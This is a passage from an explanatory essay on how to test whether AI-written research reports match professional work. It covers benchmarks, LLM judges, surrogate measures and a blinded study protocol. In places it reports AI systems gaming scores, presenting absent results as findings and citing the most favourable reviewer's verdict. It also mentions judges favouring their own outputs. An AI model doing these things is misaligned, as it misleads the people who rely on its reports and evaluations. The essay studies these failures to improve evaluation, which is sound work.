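| Firm B | 77.8% | 50.0–81.8% | 83.3% | 61.5–75.0% |

After six months, Firm A's analysts did worse than all four AI systems and Firm B's did better than all four. Much of this difference could be luck. Each firm supplied 50 reports, and "hold" recommendations don't count. If 30 recommendations remain, the 95% margin of error on a figure like 53.3% is about plus or minus 18 points. The true margin is wider, because the companies came from only three sectors and their shares tend to move together.

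A system can also game the measure by recommending "buy" on everything in a rising market, and it can leave out hard cases by calling them "hold". Haque and colleagues therefore add a second score that compares each share with the S&P 500 index and penalises a "hold" if the share moves sharply. As printed, however, the formula penalises such a "hold" more than a wrong "buy", which does not match their description.

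A more basic problem is that the AI systems wrote their reports after the analysts had published, and sometimes after the companies had announced their results. The systems were instructed to use only earlier information, and nearly all their citations were to earlier sources. But they may have read later sources without citing them, or their models may have learned later information in training. A firm that wants to rule this out has to record the forecasts before the outcomes exist.

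A report's reasoning can't be checked against share prices, so Haque and colleagues used an LLM judge. To choose one, they compared three models' judgments with those of experts on AI reports about eight companies. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 80.0% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 31.2%. They then used GPT-5 to compare AI reports with analysts' reports, and it rated Firm A's analysts at 2.84 out of 4 and the best AI system at 2.31. However, they had not tested its agreement with experts on analysts' reports, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-5 grades both kinds of report by the same standard.

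### Clients who pay and managers who decide

A firm that sells reports can record whether clients accept them, how many hours of rework they ask for, and whether they order again. These are facts about behaviour, and clients who spend money or time have some reason to be careful. But acceptance still rests partly on an impression, and clients may notice an error only after the invoice. The firm can also raise acceptance by lowering the price, choosing undemanding clients or making it tedious to complain. Rework hours are more informative if the firm records the reason for them, since changing a font may take as long as correcting a wrong debt figure.

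The measure closest to the report's purpose is the quality of the decisions people make with it. The pump maker could randomly assign suppliers to purchasing managers, give some managers the old reports and others the new ones, and compare missed deliveries and the cost of backup contracts. The firm has to count both, because a system that marks every supplier as dangerous would prevent many missed deliveries but lead managers to buy backups they don't need.

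Decisions based on a report also change the outcomes that would test its forecasts. If a report warns that a supplier will run short of cash and the manager pays the supplier early, the supplier may survive, which makes a sound warning look wrong. The firm should therefore ask for forecasts of events it can't influence much, such as whether the supplier's credit rating falls, or score forecasts about suppliers whose contracts it has left unchanged.

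### Outcomes are slow, noisy and partly luck

Whether a report's forecast comes true depends partly on luck. A sound report can be followed by a fire at the supplier's factory, and a careless one can turn out right. For a single report, an experienced reader's opinion is therefore often a better measure than the outcome. Over many reports, the luck tends to average out, and it doesn't favour either version of the system if both make forecasts about the same suppliers. A report's length doesn't affect whether the supplier goes bankrupt, but it can sway LLM judges and human readers, and the biases they share remain however many reports they grade.

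Averaging out luck takes a large sample, however. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the difference shown, at the usual 5% significance level, if the cases are independent:

| Measure | Improvement to detect | Sample for each version | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim errors | 2% to 1% | 2,300 claims | Weeks |
| Acceptance without rework | 80% to 90% | 200 reports | Weeks to months |
| Direction of forecasts | 55% to 65% right | 370 forecasts | 3 to 12 months |
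| Decisions, judged by supplier failures | 5% to 4% | 6,700 suppliers | A year or more |

Comparing both versions on the same suppliers can reduce these numbers, while clustering raises them. With several hundred suppliers, the pump maker can compare claim errors and perhaps forecasts, but it could not detect a fall in failures from 5% to 4% within a year, so it will have to rely on a faster measure.

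### When may a faster measure stand in for a slower one?

Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome they care about is death or disability years later. They often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a marker such as blood pressure that responds sooner. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review of 626 randomised trials. Of these, 17% used a surrogate as their main outcome, and only a third of that group discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

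The best-known case of a marker misleading doctors is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which ran in the late 1980s. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and drugs such as encainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. But when the trial compared the drugs with a placebo in more than 1,700 patients, the drugs increased deaths. Extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs did harm that the marker didn't measure.

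In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out the conditions for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the marker and the true outcome, and the marker must be associated with the outcome. The hardest condition is that the marker must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that among patients with the same marker value, the treatment makes no further difference. This condition did not hold for the drugs in CAST, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

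Source coverage would have to pass the same test. Among reports with equal coverage, those from version 40 would have to be as useful as those from version 1. The newer reports will be less useful if they reach 81% coverage by citing documents that the system barely used.

In practice, researchers therefore ask whether *changes* in the marker predict changes in the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that many markers predict which patients will do well but not which treatments will help. This can happen because a treatment acts on the outcome directly, another factor drives both marker and outcome, or doctors change a patient's care because of the marker. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the usual method, which is to plot the treatment's effect on the marker against its effect on the outcome, with one point for each randomised trial, and measure how closely the points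 follow a line.

For the pump maker, each point would compare two versions of the system, with the change in claim errors on one axis and the change in forecast accuracy on the other. Having many reports behind each point doesn't make up for having few points. Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments accepts a surrogate only if the lower confidence limit of the correlation is above 0.85, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*. Even with an observed correlation of 0.95, the pump maker would need about 15 version comparisons to meet that standard.

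When the correlation is weaker, the institute looks for the smallest gain in the marker that still implies a gain in the outcome. For example, if each point of improvement in the marker has been associated with 0.4 points in the outcome, and predictions have been off by up to 6 points, a 10-point improvement in the marker would predict a 4-point improvement in the outcome, but the actual improvement could easily be zero. Only an improvement of more than 15 points in the marker would support a claim that the outcome had improved.

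The relationship may also differ between kinds of treatment, and *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* allows for this in its model. Even if better search tools reduced claim errors and improved forecasts, a new prompt that reduces claim errors might not improve forecasts, because it could reduce errors by making the reports more cautious.

One disappointing result doesn't disprove a surrogate either. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which the surrogate was valid, and found that the trials detected an effect on the surrogate 76% of the time but an effect on deaths only 37% of the time. If the pump maker's claim errors fall but its forecasts show no clear change after a year, there may have been too few forecasts to show one.

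## What have comparisons with professional work shown so far?

Few published evaluations compare AI work with professionals' work. Most compare AI systems with one another or score them against a list of criteria, so at best they can show that one system's reports are better than another's or that a score rose.

### Professionals compare AI work with a colleague's

OpenAI built *GDPval* to make this comparison directly (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced for it. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Some call for spreadsheets, slides, drawings or videos, so only part of the collection resembles a professional report.

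For the 220 public tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the human's work with an AI model's, without labels showing which was which. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so testing one model took about 2,000 hours of grading.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models. The graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Parity would be above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. For example, if two professionals are equally good and 10% of their comparisons are ties, each wins or ties 55% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the figure describes AI systems in 2025.

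These verdicts all came from people, so they are direct evidence on whether AI work matches a professional's. But the blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, so some graders may have recognised the AI's work and marked it up or down for that reason.

The requests were also clearer than many that people receive at work. Professionals rated 89% of them as well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A purchasing manager who types little more than a supplier's name may therefore get a worse report than the main results suggest.

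### Appearance, serious errors and checking time

A win rate combines everything a grader notices. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was more accurate and did better on work delivered as plain text, and it lost mainly because of formatting errors. A firm that wanted written analysis might have done better with GPT-5, despite its lower overall win rate.

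Patwardhan and colleagues then tried to fix the formatting by prompting GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares that had affected more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate with human graders rose by five percentage points. That supports the claim that the work improved, but the win rate doesn't show how much of the gain was in the content. They also prompted GPT-5 to check for correctness and be less verbose, which may have improved the content as well as the formatting.

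A narrow loss and a disaster also count the same in a win rate, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate how serious GPT-5's losses were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings called the work unfit for use, including 3% that called it harmful or dangerously wrong. In another 23%, the second professional preferred GPT-5's version. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons, and by this measure up to 2% of all its work was harmful or dangerously wrong. In 300 supplier-risk reports, that would be up to about six.

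Somebody has to find those six, and checking takes time. On average, professionals needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose a professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and does the task personally if the attempt isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

For GPT-5, this is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. If nobody checks the work, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the professional. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, and the professional would be faster working without it. These figures are calculated, not observed from people at work. The calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every inadequate attempt, and they leave out any harm from errors the reviewer misses.

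### What the automated grader can replace

GDPval also has an automated grader, built on GPT-5, which compares two pieces of work much as the professionals do, but none of the win rates above come from it. The grader agreed with people 65.7% of the time, while people agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit given when only one side called a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading, and they exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks from automated grading because the grader can't grade them reliably.

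The grader agreed with the professionals most often on the weakest models, but this is little evidence of its skill. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so a program that always preferred the human's work would agree with the professionals 87.5% of the time, ignoring ties. Comparisons between closely matched work are a better test, and Hwang and colleagues also found much lower agreement when the systems were close in quality.

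The grader also agreed less with people about the more capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. If a developer tuned an OpenAI model and its automated GDPval score rose, the developer would therefore still need new human comparisons before claiming that the work had improved.

### Criteria that professionals wrote

Professionals can write the criteria and leave the grading to a model, which costs less per report. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to write 1,100 questions of the kind that they or their clients ask. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. A negative criterion might deduct points for discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

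This design avoids some of the faults in the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues studied, which had only positive weights. Each criterion also has to test exactly one thing, which makes it harder for a judge to give full credit for a partly met requirement. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. The models with the longest answers wrote nearly twice as much as the highest-scoring models, so length alone was not enough to get the top score on this benchmark.

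An LLM judge then applied the criteria to answers from 20 models. Akyürek and colleagues chose the judge by comparing three candidates with experts on 101 tasks. Two candidates agreed with the experts at a kappa of about 0.60, and the experts agreed with each other at 0.59. Such a judge applies a stated criterion about as consistently as a professional, but this is a much narrower skill than judging whether the advice is sound.

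The top scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On a "Hard" subset, they were 0.39 and 0.37. Akyürek and colleagues chose the Hard questions because the same 20 models had the lowest average scores on them, which partly explains the lower results. More importantly, the results include no answers from professionals. A lawyer who answered without seeing the rubric would probably miss some of the listed points too, so we can't tell from these scores whether 0.39 is far below professional work or close to it.

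Writing such criteria is slow, so the collections tend to be small. *ProfBench* (2025) has 7,347 human-written response-criterion pairs across finance, consulting, chemistry and physics, but only 20 tasks in each field. If a system's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its average over 20 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A firm interested only in finance could therefore miss a real gain of several points.

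### How closely judges match experts on research reports

PRBench questions call for answers in a chat. DEER and DRBench Pro test full research reports, and both check their LLM judges against specialists.

Han and colleagues took the 50 DEER tasks from an exam of very hard questions. Specialists rewrote each question as a request for a report and removed anything that gave away the answer. The mix of topics is based on 5,842 requests from users of the company's research system, but none of the tasks came from a client with a decision to make.

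To test the judging method, two specialists in the subject rated each of 45 reports. Han and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time and averaged the results over five LLM judges:

| What the judge receives | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked as the experts did |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall mark | 0.63 | 68% |
| The main dimensions as well | 0.66 | 77% |
| The detailed rubric as well | 0.64 | 76% |
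| A specialist's notes on the task as well | 0.73 | 84% |
| *Another expert, for comparison* | 0.81 | 79% |

The judge's agreement with experts rose only when it had the specialist's notes as well as the detailed rubric. If the pump maker used this method, an analyst would have to write notes on every supplier. Without them, agreement would probably be close to the figure in the third row of the table.

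If the errors are independent, correcting for noise in the experts' ratings raises the correlation from 0.73 to about 0.8. This is good evidence for ranking reports from different systems, but not for comparing them with a specialist's report.

GPT-5.2 judged the main results and gave its own reports the highest marks on four of the five dimensions. That could reflect bias or real quality. In the setting without reasoning or search, it gave its own reports the lowest marks of the four models on four of the five dimensions, so it doesn't simply score its own style higher. Comparing its marks with human ratings of the same reports could show whether it is biased in subtler ways.

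The 144 tasks in *DRBench Pro* come from Wikipedia, although its title includes the word "professional". For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 chose linked articles around a starting topic and wrote a research request. It then wrote one criterion for each link, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two subjects. Each request has about 300 criteria, and the system that writes the report is not given them. Gemini 2.5 Pro checks which ones the report meets.

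The score is the geometric mean of breadth (the report's coverage of different branches of the topic) and depth (how far it follows each branch), so a report with 64% breadth and 36% depth scores 48%. Three experts rated 72 reports from six systems on breadth, depth and overall quality. For each request, the researchers compared the experts' ranking of the reports with the ranking by score. The average rank correlations were between 0.78 and 0.83. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.83 for the combined score and 0.60 for a simple count of the criteria met.

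Among ordinary reports, then, experts tended to prefer those with better coverage. But the score counts only the relationships that a report covers, so a false statement elsewhere in the report doesn't lower the score. A system tuned to raise it could include as many related facts as possible, as the pump maker's system may have done with sources.

The model that writes the test can matter as much as the judge. For ten of the topics, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild the requests and criteria. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.5 by 5.6 points on the version written by another Claude model. On the Kimi version, it led by 2.6 points, and the two models' average ranks were almost equal. Ten topics are too few to establish favouritism, but the researchers acknowledge that the choice of model may affect the results.

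### Agreement on ordinary reports doesn't carry over to optimised ones

The agreement figures for PRBench, DEER and DRBench Pro come from reports or answers that nobody had tuned to score well with the judges. The figures can support using a judge to compare existing systems, but not to grade a system that somebody has spent three months tuning to raise its scores.

Suppose that 2% of a system's drafts contain a flaw that leads the judge to give them a very high mark they don't deserve, such as a confident summary of sources the system never read. A validation set of 45 ordinary drafts has a 40% chance of containing none of these. Even if it contains one or two, the judge's marks will still match the experts' on nearly all the rest. But if the system writes 50 drafts of each report and submits the one with the highest mark, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 50 has such a flaw.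 The judge would then be wrong about roughly 64% of the submitted reports, although it is still wrong about only 2% of individual drafts.

Training can have the same effect by making such drafts more common. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weak judge's 83% agreement with the panel was measured on answers written before training, so a developer who quoted that figure after training would have been describing answers the model no longer wrote.

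### Two research papers that the original authors rejected

Open-ended research usually has no answer key to compare a report with, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on people who had already spent months on the same question. The study took the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to powerful processors, but they couldn't look up the findings because the papers weren't public. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

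Both authors rejected the papers, one with a 2 out of 6 and the other with a 1. The agents had completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The agents failed in their reasoning, dropping their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and then presenting the lack of a result as a finding. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

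The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But some faults didn't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review. Only the agents' papers were graded, so the scores show that they fell short of the conference's standard, but not how far they were behind the human papers. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar results on one of the two questions. Two questions in one field can't establish how well agents do research in general, but the results count against the claim that these systems matched professional work.

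The experiment also tested AI reviewers. As they worked, the agents sent their drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to a copy of the model that saw only the paper. The copy never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A developer would make the same mistake by consulting several judges and citing the most favorable verdict.

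The harsher AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples. But they listed these alongside minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the harsh reviewers can recognise good research.

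Blind peer review would keep reviewers from knowing that the author is an AI, but it has other problems. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

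### How often studies of self-improving systems test for luck

Developers who claim that an AI system improves itself face the same problem as the pump maker, except that the system proposes the changes. Chen and colleagues surveyed how studies support this claim. They searched the preprint server arXiv up to 17 October 2026 for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. Of the 173 papers they found, 114 ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of those described their own system as recursively self-improving.

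Sixty percent of the 90 evaluated the final system on tasks held out from selection, but only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the result each time. Held-out tasks show whether one final system is better than its starting point. Reruns are needed to tell whether the process would produce a better system again, because the outcome can vary, as it did between Zhou's runs with a Google model.

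An AI assistant did the first classification of every paper, and a person then independently classified a random sample. When a third reader settled their 177 disagreements without knowing who had made which choice, the person was right in 174 of them. The settled figures for the 22 papers in the sample that claimed self-improvement are lower:

| Evidence reported | All 90 studies | Sample checked by people |
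|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks not used for selection | 60% | 45% |
| At least two audited reruns of the whole loop | 22% | 14% |

With only 22 papers, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 27% to 65% for the first figure and 5% to 33% for the second. The AI assistant still made far more errors than the person, and Chen and colleagues think the full survey probably overstates how often studies kept their evaluation tasks separate.

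The survey isn't a sample of report-writing systems. In 65 of the 90 studies, a program or an answer key could check the results, which is rarely possible for a report's overall conclusion. Of the 25 studies with open-ended or mixed tasks, only one used human raters alone for its audit, four used a model alone, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five had no audit beyond the development tasks. The survey also leaves out studies that describe their work in other terms and studies that companies never publish.

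### The evaluations side by side

In the table below, only GDPval and Haque and colleagues' study of investment reports compare AI work with professionals' work on the same tasks, and only the investment study includes a measure based on later events. The scores from DEER, DRBench Pro and PRBench can support a claim that one system scores higher than another. The scores' agreement with experts makes it more likely that the higher-scoring reports are better, as long as nobody has optimised against the judge.

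| Evaluation | Task source | Judge | Professional comparator | Blinding | Expert time | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues | Work from 44 occupations | Professionals | Yes | Partial | Over 1 hour per comparison | Wins and ties |
| DEER, Han and colleagues | Exam questions rewritten by specialists | GPT-5.2 and a claim checker | None | No human reports to hide | 90 ratings to test the judge | Marks out of 10 |
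| *DRBench Pro* | Wikipedia links chosen by a model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | No human reports to hide | 216 report ratings to test the score | Coverage of linked topics |
| PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues | Questions from professionals and clients | An LLM with experts' criteria | None | No human answers to hide | Regrading on 101 tasks to test the judge | Share of rubric points |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Two unpublished research papers | Original authors | Original papers, not graded | None | Days per review | Conference score, 1 to 6 |
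| Haque and colleagues | Investment reports on 25 companies | Company results and share prices, with GPT-5 for reasoning | 100 analyst reports | Not needed for outcomes | Checks of GPT-5 on 8 companies | Forecast errors and share-price direction |

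## What study would justify the claim that the reports are good?

None of these evaluations compares AI reports with professionals' work, hides which is which, and later checks whose conclusions held up. If the pump maker wants to claim that its system's supplier-risk reports are good enough to replace an analyst's, it could do all three in one study.

### The protocol

Each step prevents a particular mistake.

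1. The firm writes down the claim, the intended reader and the margin that matters before anyone produces a report. Otherwise it could pick whichever claim the results happened to support.
2. The developers freeze one version of the system. If they kept changing it, the version in use would not be the version tested.
3. Someone outside the development team draws new suppliers at random from the contracts due for renewal, and the developers never see the list. This prevents tuning to the test and the choice of easy cases.
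4. Experienced analysts write reports on the same suppliers from the same documents, with a deadline and fee that the firm later discloses. A rushed or badly paid analyst would be too easy to beat.
5. Both kinds of report follow one template and word limit, and a program removes marks of origin. This keeps reviewers from rewarding length or judging the author instead of the report.
6. A computer assigns reviewers at random and shuffles the order of the two reports. The reviewers are credit analysts who wrote none of the reports and do not answer to the developers. Nobody can then steer a weak report to a lenient reviewer.
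7. The reviewers receive the accounts, court records and other sources. Without them, they could judge only how convincing a report sounds.
8. They rate accuracy, omissions, reasoning and usefulness separately, and only then say which report they prefer. If they gave the preference first, it would colour the other ratings.
9. An auditor draws claims at random from each report and checks them against the documents. This catches false statements that reviewers overlook.
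10. Every report includes dated forecasts, which the firm scores a year later. Analysts and reviewers may share a wrong idea of what makes suppliers fail, and only later events can reveal it.
11. The firm publishes every result, including failures, so that readers do not see only the favourable ones.
12. The firm retires the suppliers from future tests, because developers will learn from the published results.

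### What to hold fixed

A test on large manufacturers with published accounts gives little evidence about small private suppliers. Researchers often claim more than they tested. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, 30% of the 90 studies presented a wider scope in the title, abstract or introduction than their experiments covered. In the sample that people checked, the share was 55%.

A system that searches the web is difficult to freeze. Even with the randomness removed from a model's word choice, the search index and the retrieved documents can still change, as Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of research on how AI search engines choose sources. In one study in the survey, researchers repeated queries on four engines over 45 days. The number of sources that two runs had in common, divided by the number that appeared in either, was about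 0.34 to 0.42. At that rate, two runs that each cite ten sources share five or six. Runs less than 24 hours apart differed about as much.

The same product name can also refer to different systems, such as a website and a programming interface. The firm should therefore record the exact configuration, produce all the reports within a few days and keep every document the system retrieved. The firm should also submit the first report the system writes on each supplier, unless purchasing managers will get the best of several drafts too.

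If the study compares two versions of the system, Chen and colleagues recommend giving both the same budget. Otherwise a new version that makes 200 searches per report might beat an old one that makes 20 only because it searches more.

### Can reviewers tell which report a machine wrote?

Reviewers can often tell which reports an AI wrote. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), radiologists identified unedited AI reports with 85% accuracy. After people edited the reports, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than chance. The pump maker can't have people edit its system's reports, because the study would then test the editor as well as the system.

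*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) removed the templates, fonts and layouts from 15 human-written papers before ten experts rated them alongside five AI-written ones. Removing formatting can make a report harder to read, as may have happened with Elicit's. If analysts and the system both write in the firm's template from the start, no formatting has to be removed. Setting a word limit in advance is also fairer than cutting finished reports, because each author can decide what to leave out.

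The firm should then check whether the blinding worked by asking reviewers, after their verdict, to guess which report came from the system. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) did this with 32 clinicians, who each saw five pairs of medical case reports. It counted clinicians as unable to tell the reports apart consistently if they guessed right at most three times out of five, and most fell into this group. This standard is lenient, since a clinician who recognises the AI's report 70% of the time would still be counted this way 47% of the time. Pooling all 160 guesses would be a stricter test. A high rate of correct guesses would not prove bias, because reviewers may have recognised the system's reports by their faults.

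### How many suppliers the study needs

Suppose the firm wants to be able to detect that reviewers prefer the system's report in 60% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent comparisons is

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

If three reviewers read each pair and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the three verdicts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, by the formula for correlated judges. The firm then needs 104 suppliers and 312 verdicts. Each verdict requires reading two reports at 1.5 hours each, which leaves time to open the sources, so the reviews take 936 expert hours in total.

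Analysts also have to write a report on each supplier. If one takes seven hours, the average for a GDPval task, the total depends on how many reviewers read each pair:

| Reviewers per pair | Suppliers | Reviewing hours | Writing hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 582 | 1,358 | 1,940 |
| 2 | 127 | 762 | 889 | 1,651 |
| 3 | 104 | 936 | 728 | 1,664 |
| 5 | 86 | 1,290 | 602 | 1,892 |

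Two or three reviewers per pair cost about the same, and three give a majority verdict. The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, so the firm should estimate it in a small pilot. If it is 0.6, the study would need 143 suppliers with three reviewers per pair. Detecting a preference of 55% instead of 60% would take 418 suppliers, which may be more than the firm has.

### Showing that the reports are no worse

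The firm only needs to show that the system is about as good as its analysts. Failing to find a difference wouldn't show that, because a small enough study will rarely find one even if it exists.

A *non-inferiority test* asks whether the system could be worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. Suppose the purchasing managers would accept the system if reviewers preferred its report in at least 40% of pairs, counting a tie as half a win. The system passes if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 40%. Four possible results show how this differs from the usual test:

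| System preferred | Independent comparisons | 95% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Passes the 40% margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20 | 26–66% | No | No |
| 45% | 195 | 38–52% | No | No |
| 48% | 195 | 41–55% | No | Yes |
| 45% | 1,000 | 42–48% | Yes, worse | Yes |

In the first three rows, the firm could truthfully report "no significant difference", but only the third of these supports the claim that the system is nearly as good as the analysts. In the last row, the system is measurably worse, but by less than the managers said they would mind.

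If the reports are truly equal, this test needs about 105 suppliers, almost the same as before. If reviewers really prefer the system's report in 47% of pairs, it needs 213, because 47% is closer to the margin.

A real study's margin can be much narrower. *SIFTING* (2026), which tests a system that extracts lung cancer stages from clinical reports, used a margin of 0.5%. The study replaced one human reader at random with the system and tested whether agreement within the panel fell by more than that margin. Because it measured agreement rather than accuracy, a system that shared the readers' mistakes could pass.

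Careless reviewing makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If reviewers would prefer the system's report in 35% of pairs when reading carefully, but decide half of the pairs at random, its expected win rate rises to 42.5%. The firm can guard against this by planting a serious error in one report in some pairs and checking that reviewers notice. It also needs a separate limit on serious errors, because a system can make them and still have a high win rate.

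The analysts' reports should remain the standard for later versions. If the firm tests each new version only against the previous one, every version could be slightly worse and still pass.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Reviewers' time is the largest cost, so the firm may want an LLM judge to mark most of the reports and use experts only to correct it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of predictions. It gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the predictions were made. For an average mark, the formula is

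corrected average = judge's average on all reports + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the expert sample

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for pass-or-fail marks and shows that it is unbiased at any sample size if the two samples are independent.

Suppose the judge marks reports by the old and new versions on 300 suppliers, out of 100 points. Experts mark a random sample of 40 reports from each version:

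| Version | Judge's average | Average expert − judge difference | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 66 | −5 | 61 |
| New | 78 | −14 | 64 |

The judge's marks show a gain of 12 points, but the corrected gain is 3. The judge overrated both versions, and tuning caused it to overrate the new one more.

The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 40 reports per version. If the judge's marks and the expert–judge differences both have a standard deviation of 12, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −3 to 9, so the new version may be no better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against subtracting the average error and then treating the adjusted marks as if experts had given them all. In the example, that would narrow the interval to between 1 and 5 and make an uncertain result look like an improvement.

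The experts must review a random sample of the optimised system's own reports. If the firm measured the judge's error only on the old version and applied it to both, it would subtract 5 points from each score and still report a gain of 12. The firm also can't respond to odd early results by adding reports to the sample. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that the choice of tasks does not depend on earlier results, though other methods exist for cases where it does.

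*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same estimated judge error rates can make a comparison much less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A prediction-powered correction with separate expert labels for each model got the direction right, but it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 excluded the true lead of 4.8.

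That judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler measures this ability as the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one 0. This judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When a judge is this weak, or its scores on the two systems differ this much, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable estimate.

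### High agreement does not remove the need for a correction

Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 student essays on four topics. Six models from different companies marked every essay, and their average mark agreed well with those of trained human raters on a random sample of 30 essays per topic (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The differences between topics in the models' marks were highly significant, but human marks for all 860 essays did not differ significantly between topics. The models had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. With the correction, the differences in the models' marks were no longer significant.

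In simulations, Arawjo found that for most measures of agreement on graded marks, the risk of a false finding was greatest when judge and humans agreed closely. A likely reason is that a noisy judge's random errors hide its bias, which would show up as a clear difference if the judge were precise. The firm therefore has to apply the correction even when the judge agrees closely with its experts.

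A better judge does make the expert sample go further. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and experts' marks, *m* the number of reports that experts mark, and *N* the total, the sample is worth about

*m* / [1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*)]

expert-marked reports. With 30 expert marks, 300 judge marks and a ρ² of 0.4, that is 47. Even an unlimited number of judge marks would raise it only to 50. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and at least 30 expert marks for each version, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. Developers must also keep the expert sample separate from the reports they use to improve the judge. If they adjust the judge's prompt after looking at where it disagreed with the experts, the correction will underestimate its errors.

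The correction estimates what the experts would have said about all the reports, so it carries over any mistakes they share.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the reviewers

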